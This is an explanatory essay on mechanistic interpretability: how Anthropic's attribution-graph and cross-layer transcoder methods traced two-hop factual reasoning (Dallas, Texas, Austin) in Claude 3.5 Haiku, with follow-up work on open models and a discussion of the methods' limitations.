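# Two-hop reasoning in Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model"

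## What a two-hop question is and how to trace a model's answer to one

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". This seems to require two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A two-hop question is one whose answer requires joining two facts. The unstated item that links the facts, here Texas, is called the bridge entity.

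A model could get to "Austin" by first finding Texas and then finding the capital of Texas. It could also take a shortcut, meaning any route from the question to the answer that does not pass through the bridge entity, Texas. The most obvious shortcut is to recall the answer from memory, since Dallas and Austin often appear together in text about Texas, and the training data may well contain a sentence almost identical to the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence that Haiku uses both routes on the same prompt.

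The answer alone doesn't show whether the model joined two facts or recalled a memorised pair, since both routes produce the same word. Correct answers about other cities are limited evidence that it joined facts, because a large enough training set could supply a memorised pair for each city. If the model had written "Dallas is in Texas" before answering, anyone could read that step. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought. Haiku wrote no such step, so if it joined two facts, it did so inside the computation that produced a single word. Reasoning with no written intermediate step is called latent reasoning, and researchers have to look inside the model to find it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that the Anthropic team used.

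### Inside a transformer

Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces new text one token at a time. Each token of the prompt starts as a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, so at any depth the list is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine each token's probability of coming next.

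Attention and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) both add information to the stream. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. This is how information about "Dallas" can reach the word "is", where the model has to produce its answer. An MLP works within one position. It consists of many neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function and adds a result back.

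Researchers usually can't tell whether a model is representing Texas by watching a single neuron, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

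That premise is less certain now than it seemed in March 2025. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1 and that most neurons, even in very large models, can be studied directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The question is still disputed. inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) tested 23 open models and found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons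 on each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a person would have far more neurons to examine even if every one made sense.

This dispute matters less for the Dallas question than one might expect. Ameisen and colleagues say that most of their procedure would also work with plain neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later used neurons to trace the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

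### Training the transcoder

The Anthropic team used features instead of neurons. Features are learned units, each inactive on most text, that often correspond to a concept a person can name. They are part of a cross-layer transcoder, a network that Ameisen and colleagues trained to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLP layers.

Each feature belongs to a layer and takes its input from the residual stream there. Writing $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

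$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ picks out the direction in the stream to which one feature responds. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. An active feature then contributes to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, with separate decoder weights for each. The reconstructed output at layer $\ell$ therefore draws on all features up to that point:

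$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of two losses. One measures how far the reconstruction falls from the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$ over all $L$ layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\rVert^2$$

With this loss alone, nothing would stop thousands of features from firing on every token, which would leave researchers no better off than with neurons. The other loss puts a price on activity:

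$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features in a layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily training penalizes feature activity relative to error. The tanh function rises and levels off at 1, and $c$ controls how soon. A very active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty behaves roughly like a count of the active features. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The team aimed for the low hundreds because, judged by eye, such numbers seemed to give readable graphs in early trials.

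A transcoder is better suited to tracing influences across an MLP than a sparse autoencoder, the more familiar tool. An autoencoder rebuilds the numbers at one point in the model out of sparse features. It describes what the model represents at that point but not how the MLP got from one representation to the next, so following an influence across the MLP still requires going through the neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that an autoencoder feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and that the resulting circuits can become too large to handle. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so an influence can be traced without going through the neurons.

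Arora and colleagues think the field gave up on neurons too early. They complain that Ameisen and colleagues never reported the obvious comparison, which is to run the same gradient-based tracing on neurons instead of features. In their own tests on subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, making neurons comparable to autoencoder features. Those tests did not include cross-layer transcoders, so they don't show how much those would add.

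The reason for using cross-layer rather than per-layer transcoders, which give each MLP its own transcoder, is more practical. Transformers tend to carry information forward by amplifying it in layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder represents this as a long chain of near-duplicate features. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. In a comparison on a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter chains are easier to read, and a missing link in the transcoder is less likely to break them. However, a cross-layer feature can skip steps that the original model takes.

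It also takes more compute to train per feature, because the number of decoder weights grows with the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate training times for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. A transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter model, and one with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model.

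### The local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. It matches the original only roughly, because errors at one layer feed into the next. With the best transcoder for a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity. At every layer and position, they add a correction equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version. These corrections appear in the finished graph as error nodes, which represent activity that no feature accounts for and nobody can interpret. The team also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.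 The model uses these denominators to rescale the stream before each component uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, describes detaching both the attention patterns and the denominators from the computation in code, so that gradients treat them as constants.

Freezing attention is the most consequential choice in the procedure. Attention patterns depend nonlinearly on the residual stream. While they are free to change, the effect of a Dallas feature on a Texas feature depends on everything else in the stream, so no single number can describe it. Once researchers fix the patterns, the effect is a constant multiplied by the Dallas feature's activation. However, the resulting graph doesn't explain the patterns themselves. It can show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the model attended to "Dallas" at "is". Four months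 after the Dallas result, a follow-up from Anthropic (2025) introduced a way to break down attention as well.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the one prompt it is built for. The corrections force this match even if the transcoder is badly trained, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Whether the local replacement model works by the same steps as the original is a separate question, which they call mechanistic faithfulness.

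### Edges, influence and pruning

The attribution graph is a diagram of what influenced what in the local replacement model. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the error nodes, and the likeliest output tokens (enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten). For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$,

$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

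where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. To get the weight, Ameisen and colleagues add up every linear route from the source to the target, whether it runs straight along the residual stream or crosses between positions through the frozen attention. In effect the weight measures how well the source's contribution, once it arrives, lines up with the direction to which the target responds. If a Dallas feature had an activation of 4 and its weight to a Texas feature were 0.5 (both numbers invented), the edge would be 2. A negative weight means that the source suppresses the target.

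Multiplying by the activation makes the edge specific to the prompt. Because millions of features share one residual stream, some that never fire together have large weights between them, and those weights don't affect what the model does. This definition also makes a feature's total input, before the threshold, exactly equal to the sum of its incoming edges.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes matter, the method has to count indirect effects as well as direct ones, since Dallas might affect Austin mainly by way of Texas. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of $A^2$ then give the strength of all two-step paths, those of $A^3$ all three-step paths, and so on, where the strength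 of a path is the product of its edges. Total influence is the sum of all the powers:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The sum ends because edges only run forwards through the model. The following small example shows the arithmetic with invented numbers. In it, "say a capital" stands for features that push the model towards naming a capital city.

| Input to ↓ from → | Dallas | capital | Texas | say a capital |
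|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| say a capital | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Dallas has a direct edge to Austin of strength 0.2, which is a shortcut past the bridge entity, Texas. It also has a two-step path through Texas of strength 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so its total influence on Austin is 0.7. The word "capital" has an influence of 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the two prompt words together account for all of the influence on Austin.

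When a graph includes error nodes, the influences that can be interpreted no longer add up to this total. If Texas took only 0.6 of its input from Dallas and 0.4 from an error node, the path through Texas would shrink to 0.3 and the influence of Dallas to 0.5. The error node, which can't be interpreted, would account for 0.2 of the influence on Austin.

An influence of 0.5 through Texas does not mean that removing Texas would halve the probability of "Austin". The calculation also uses absolute values, so an edge that pushes against "Austin" counts as much as an equally strong edge that pushes towards it.

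To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the outputs and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, but the choice greatly affects how much of the graph a reader sees. On one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 95% kept 236 nodes, the default kept 55, and 70% kept 27.

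### Labels and supernodes

At this stage the nodes are only numbered units, and the researchers have to work out what each one represents. For each feature, they look at the text that activates it most, the output tokens it promotes, and its neighbours in the graph. Features in early layers are usually easy to label because they respond to particular words. Many features in late layers are also easy because they push the model towards a particular output, and these get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work. The team sometimes started from machine-written labels but found human ones more reliable.

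Human labels are sometimes wrong too. In a study of addition, researchers thought a feature meant "6 plus 9" in the final digits, but checking it against every possible sum showed that it meant "the sum ends in 5". A feature for a concept like Texas can't be checked this way.

Another difficulty is that one concept rarely corresponds to one feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. So they merge features with related meanings by hand into supernodes. What counts as related depends on the prompt. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about Texas law and government, but it can join a Texas supernode because the legal part of its meaning is irrelevant to this prompt. The researchers generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another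 and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

Grouping features by hand can lead researchers to find what they expect. Someone who already suspects that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step will see Texas features as belonging together. Lindsey and colleagues partly guarded against this by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, which means changing a feature's activity in the original model. The finished diagram of labelled boxes and arrows is a hypothesis about Haiku, which they tested with these interventions.

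## Testing whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas to reach Austin

### The paths in the graph

The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt contains two chains that start at different words and meet near the output. In the first, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, with some contribution from features for the word "state". In the second, features for "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups push the model towards "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say Austin" features.

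It takes both chains to single out Austin. Texas features alone would also suit Houston, and "say a capital" features alone would suit any capital city.

The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin", a shortcut that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs "genuine two-step reasoning internally" on this prompt, alongside shortcut reasoning. They don't say how much of the answer comes from each route. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, so the claim is about this prompt and not about two-hop questions in general.

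All of this describes the replacement model. The interventions test whether it also holds for Haiku itself.

### Suppressing one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues first inhibited each group of features in turn. They set the features to a negative multiple of their original values rather than to zero, so a feature that had been adding something to the residual stream now subtracted it. They then measured the activity of the other groups and looked at Haiku's most likely next words.

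Inhibiting the Dallas features reduced the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" directly led Haiku to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The feature groups that held steady are more informative than the ones that fell, because strongly perturbing almost any active part of a model might make "Austin" less likely. It was harder to predict that suppressing the "capital" features would leave the Texas features unchanged, or that the model would still name state capitals with its Dallas features suppressed. Both results are consistent with one chain of features determining the kind of answer and the other determining the state.

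However, they don't establish that Haiku goes through Texas. The chain through Texas and the shortcut both start at Dallas, so suppressing Dallas disrupts both. A model that had only memorised the pair Dallas and Austin, and that also tended to name a capital after the word "capital", could lose "Austin" and offer other capitals in just the same way. The fall in the Texas features shows that Dallas drives Texas, which is the first hop. It leaves open whether Texas drives Austin. (Some of the effects of one group on another also follow automatically from how the team applies the intervention, which is why Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on what the model outputs.)

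### Replacing Texas with another place

The swap experiments test the second hop, from Texas to Austin. If Haiku uses its representation of Texas to produce the answer, then replacing that representation with another state's should make Haiku output the other state's capital.

To find the features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". The resulting graph had the same shape, with Oakland, California and "say Sacramento" in the places of Dallas, Texas and "say Austin". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features. Haiku answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places:

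| Prompt that supplied the features | Put in place of Texas | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| the state containing Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| the state containing Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| the province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| the country containing Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| the empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

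The substitution results are much better evidence for the middle step than the inhibition results. The prompt still contained "Dallas", and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". Whatever mechanism Haiku uses to get from Texas to Austin also works for California and Georgia.

For some replacements, researchers had to inject the new features more strongly before the answer changed, and in each of these cases the new place was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit this prompt sets up, which seems plausible because the prompt asks about a state. California and Georgia are cleaner tests because they didn't need the stronger injection, which makes the result less like anything the model does by itself.

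The researchers did not suppress the Dallas features during this swap, so the direct shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" was still there, but it wasn't strong enough to keep "Austin" as the top answer. The result doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes without intervention, because they chose how strongly to inject California.

The California features may already carry some of the answer, which would explain the result without a second hop. If representing California partly consists of preparing to output "Sacramento", the swap may have inserted the answer along with the state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, tests this explanation on the newer Claude 4.5 models.

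It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in the residual stream for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the word now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The derivative measures how a small change there affects the last layer at position $t'$, which is the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over a thousand prompts, so that the result reflects what a direction generally does and not its role in one sentence. Multiplying by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction per word.

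To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of the residual stream lies along each concept's direction, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the word "spider" appears in its middle layers although it is not in the text. When the researchers swapped spider for ant, the model answered "6". Across 50 two-hop prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

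The researchers then compared swapping the middle concept with swapping the answer itself, at different layers. If the spider direction worked only because it partly encoded the answer, "8", both swaps should take effect at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. This is evidence against that explanation for these models and makes it less likely for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though nobody ran the same comparison on the Dallas prompt.

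Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced France with China in prompts that asked for the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. A direction that encoded only "Beijing" would have changed only the capital. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed most often where the original concept had been only weakly present, so swapping a single concept direction is far from a universal way to control which concept the model uses.

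### The same question in Gemma and Llama

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers have looked for the Texas step in open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, traced "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in Gemma-2-2B. Texas features became active first and "Say Austin" features after them, but shortcut paths also led directly from Dallas to Austin. Both routes therefore appear in a much weaker model, which suggests that the mixture isn't peculiar to Haiku. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) has since presented a version of the Dallas graph that also breaks down attention, built with a tool for Qwen3-1.7B, but it reports no interventions on the graph.

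The Gemma result is only a graph, but *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports swaps on the same model for all 50 US states. Researchers might also see a Texas step because they grouped the features by hand. The paper's method instead tests each feature on a handful of related prompts and assigns it to a group by fixed rules. On the Dallas prompt, it sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, including Texas, "Say (capital)" and "Say (Austin)". A person annotating the same graph had used 21 features in five groups.

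They then tried to turn the answer for each of the other 49 states into "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38. Random features, matched for number and layer, succeeded for none, and the most influential features, chosen regardless of meaning, succeeded for 6. Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features.

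So the labels pick out something that matters in Gemma. But this is a looser test of the middle step than swapping Texas for California. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried every combination of the city, state and capital features and counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. Some combinations amplify features for the target capital itself, which could change the answer without a second hop. The rules don't entirely remove human expectations either, because a language model first picks out relevant concepts, such as Texas, and then writes the test prompts around them.

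Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B the question and traced the answer through the model's own neurons instead of learned features. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku's graph: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capitals of other states.

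Suppressing Texas is a useful addition because it targets the middle of the chain, unlike suppressing Dallas in Haiku. However, the first two steps aren't clearly separate in this circuit. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas, so it arguably already represents the state. Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by how meaningful their descriptions are could also introduce selection bias, although steering checks whether the chosen neurons matter.

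In Llama, the most influential member of the "say a capital" group is a neuron in layer 23. Arora and colleagues scaled its activity between zero and twice the normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, they could disrupt the second hop so that the model gave the result of the first, answering with the state instead of the capital, for example "Texas" instead of "Austin".

### Which questions have a visible middle step

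State capitals are an easy case because the facts are well known and there are only 50 of them. A year before the Dallas result, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models for two-hop reasoning on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. A typical prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity, or intermediate answer, is Stevie Wonder.

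For the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls the bridge entity at the end of its description, here the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They took the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at that point and converted it to word probabilities as if it were the last layer:

$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{\ell} = \log \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\, W_U\right)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

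Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the model's logits, and the subscript refers to the first token of the name. They then measured how often this score was higher for "the singer of 'Superstition'" than for a description of someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". If the description made no difference, the score would be higher about half the time.

To test the second hop, they shifted the residual stream in the direction that most increases this recall score and checked whether the model's answer to the two-hop prompt moved closer to its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". By chance, this would again happen half the time.

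At the best layer, the first hop succeeded 71% of the time in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 78% in the largest (70 billion). The second hop succeeded between 61% and 65% of the time and did not improve with size. Both hops succeeded together on 46% of prompts in the smallest model, where chance is 25%. That is about the product of the two separate rates, so a successful first hop doesn't seem to have made a successful second hop much more likely. Results varied widely by prompt type, with strong evidence for the whole pathway in up to 23% of types and almost none in others.

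These weak second-hop figures don't contradict the swap in Haiku. Yang and colleagues recorded only the direction of a tiny change, at one layer and one position, across tens of thousands of prompts of many types. They note that their measurement would miss reasoning spread over several layers, so their figures are something of a lower bound. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, made a large change to many features on a single prompt. The older study does, however, rule out treating the Dallas circuit as the normal way for a model to answer any two-hop question.

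Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, give a better idea of when to expect a middle step. They gave Llama 3 (3B) tasks that required applying one function and then another, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. They looked only at cases where the model got each hop and the combined answer right, and converted the residual stream to words at every layer, much as Yang and colleagues had. On the Spanish task, the English antonym appeared clearly before the answer. On a task that went from a film to its director's year of birth, no trace of the director appeared, even though the answers were correct.

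Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each example by the best reciprocal rank that the middle item reached, which is 1 if it is the top word, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Most scores were either low or high, with 82% either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

The geometry of the task predicted much of the difference. The test for each task was how well one fixed shift, added to the model's embedding of the question, would land near its representation of the answer. The better a single shift worked, the weaker the signs of a middle step, with an $r^2$ of 0.65 across tasks. The model seems to skip the middle step when one shift can take it from question to answer. One shift may work well for film directors because the fit uses only the first token of the answer, and most directors' birth years begin with the same few digits.

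Researchers also tested whether the visible intermediate results affect the model's answer. They took the model's activity while it was translating one word's antonym into German and patched it into a second run, which asked for a different word's antonym in Spanish. This made the second run's original answer less likely and the Spanish antonym of the first run's word more likely. The effects were smaller on tasks about companies and their products.

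Not finding a middle concept is weaker evidence than finding one, since a model could store it in a form that this method can't convert to words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part that can be read as words seems to matter most. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits the model's representation of a middle concept into a part that the Jacobian lens can read, typically 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the readable part redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the readable part was held fixed. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick used a cruder conversion that is less reliable in early layers, so it may have missed some middle concepts in Llama.

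The wording of the prompts probably matters as well. Khandelwal and Pavlick mostly showed the model ten pairs, such as a film title and a year, without stating how they were related, because they worried that spelling out the two functions would bias it towards using both. The Dallas prompt does spell them out, and its phrase "the state containing Dallas" describes Texas, which could lead the model to represent Texas before working out the capital.

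## Where the tracing and the tests can mislead

### Choosing the prompt

Anyone who repeats this work on their own prompts will probably find most of the graphs unhelpful. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample shaped by what their tools can detect.

The Dallas prompt avoids the known causes of failure in the tracing. Lindsey and colleagues list long prompts (they had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens), long chains of internal reasoning, obscure names, answers with no single decisive token, and answers that copy an earlier word. The Dallas prompt is short, concerns a famous city, needs two steps and has a one-word answer. With an obscure town, the transcoder would probably lack the relevant features, and error nodes would dominate the graph. With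 a longer chain of facts, the tracing would lose information at every step. In either case, a middle step might be missing from the graph only because of the method's limits. The figure of a quarter is therefore the tracing's success rate and doesn't estimate how often Haiku reasons in two steps.

Case selection is less of a problem for the claim about this one prompt. The team tried to run interventions only after choosing the cases, so they presumably picked Dallas for its clear graph, not because the swap to Sacramento worked. They also report an intervention that failed. According to the graph, activating a feature for unknown names should have made Haiku decline to answer, but it didn't. They describe such failures as uncommon.

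### Activity that the transcoder misses

Haiku's transcoder has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged over layers, with about 235 features active per token. The best transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5% with 88 active features. So Haiku's reconstruction error is about twice as large, even though its transcoder has more features active per token.

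What they miss enters the graph as error nodes. These feed other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back from "Austin" stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that come from features or prompt words instead of error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths that run all the way from the prompt to the output. In the earlier invented example, where an error node accounted for 0.2 of the influence on "Austin", the replacement score would be 0.8.

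The research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Its graph for this prompt scored 0.80 for completeness and only 0.61 for replacement. The graph accounted for most of the individual links, but nearly two-fifths of the influence on the answer couldn't be traced back to the prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that even the graphs they highlight contain significant contributions from error nodes. An error node that promotes "say Austin" might carry information about Texas or a memorised association with Dallas. Nobody can tell which, so the relative size of the two routes is uncertain. The error nodes can't explain why Haiku answered "Sacramento" after the swap, because the researchers ran that experiment on Haiku itself.

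### Holding attention fixed

The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so on some prompts it omits the interesting part of the explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" when that option is correct. It did not show how the model had chosen 1945 over the other years.

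The researchers also usually hold attention fixed during interventions, which can change the result. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Haiku began to comply, then refused when it started a new sentence. When the researchers set the "new sentence" features to zero and held attention fixed, Haiku mostly still refused, but in different words. It kept complying when they made the same intervention and let attention change in response.

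The risk seems smaller for the Dallas prompt. Haiku has to draw on the word "Dallas" whether it recalls a memorized Dallas-Austin pair or first identifies Texas, so explaining the attention would probably do little to show which it does. Still, replacing Texas with California while holding attention fixed shows only how Haiku responds when it attends to the same words as before.

### Deciding which features count as Dallas

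The published diagram of the Dallas prompt shows only a small part of the full graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of a model's behaviour such hand-picked diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. The full Dallas graph also has a late feature that suppresses "Austin" in contexts where "Austin" is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect, but aren't sure, that features like this regulate the model's confidence.

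The boundaries between groups matter more for the two-hop question. Some groups are very mixed, such as the "Michael Jordan" group in another graph, which includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Suppose a feature in the Dallas graph responds to several Texan cities. Its edge to Austin looks like a shortcut if the researchers put it in the Dallas group, but counts as the second hop if they put it in the Texas group. The Dallas group that Arora and colleagues found in Llama has the same ambiguity.

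Automatic grouping makes these choices more consistent, but the method in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* starts from a finished graph, so it can't correct a mistake in the tracing.

### Whether the transcoder uses the same steps

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could mislead, because it can match an MLP's outputs through a different computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to two programs that sort the same list by different methods. The difference between the transcoder and the MLP may only show on inputs unlike the training data.

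Olah demonstrates this with a network that computes absolute values, using two neurons for each input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder can memorise an input even when the network it is trained to imitate has memorised nothing. Olah found this with a network that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the transcoder's training data, one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up about 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned a feature devoted to that input, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. This happened only when training combined repetition with a sparsity penalty. Penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the network's removed the memorised feature. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

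If text linking Dallas and Austin is common in the transcoder's training data, the transcoder might learn an association between them that Haiku doesn't use.

In one of their two main tests of faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues ablated (switched off) each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the features downstream changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features in the same order. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, at least over short distances. They don't say which model they used for this test, but the faithfulness tests reported alongside it used the 18-layer research model.

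They then made the same change to the 18-layer model and to its local replacement model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, where the direction of the effects drifted gradually and their size could become badly wrong. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activity better but did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, so low reconstruction error does not guarantee faithfulness.

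Both results suggest trusting single links in the Dallas graph more than the whole chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin, which is why the interventions matter so much. However, neither result was measured on Haiku.

### Effects that the procedure guarantees

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, which makes it awkward to change. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. Some of what the original model does at layer 3 results from what it did at layer 2, so adding the feature's contribution at both layers could count part of its effect twice.

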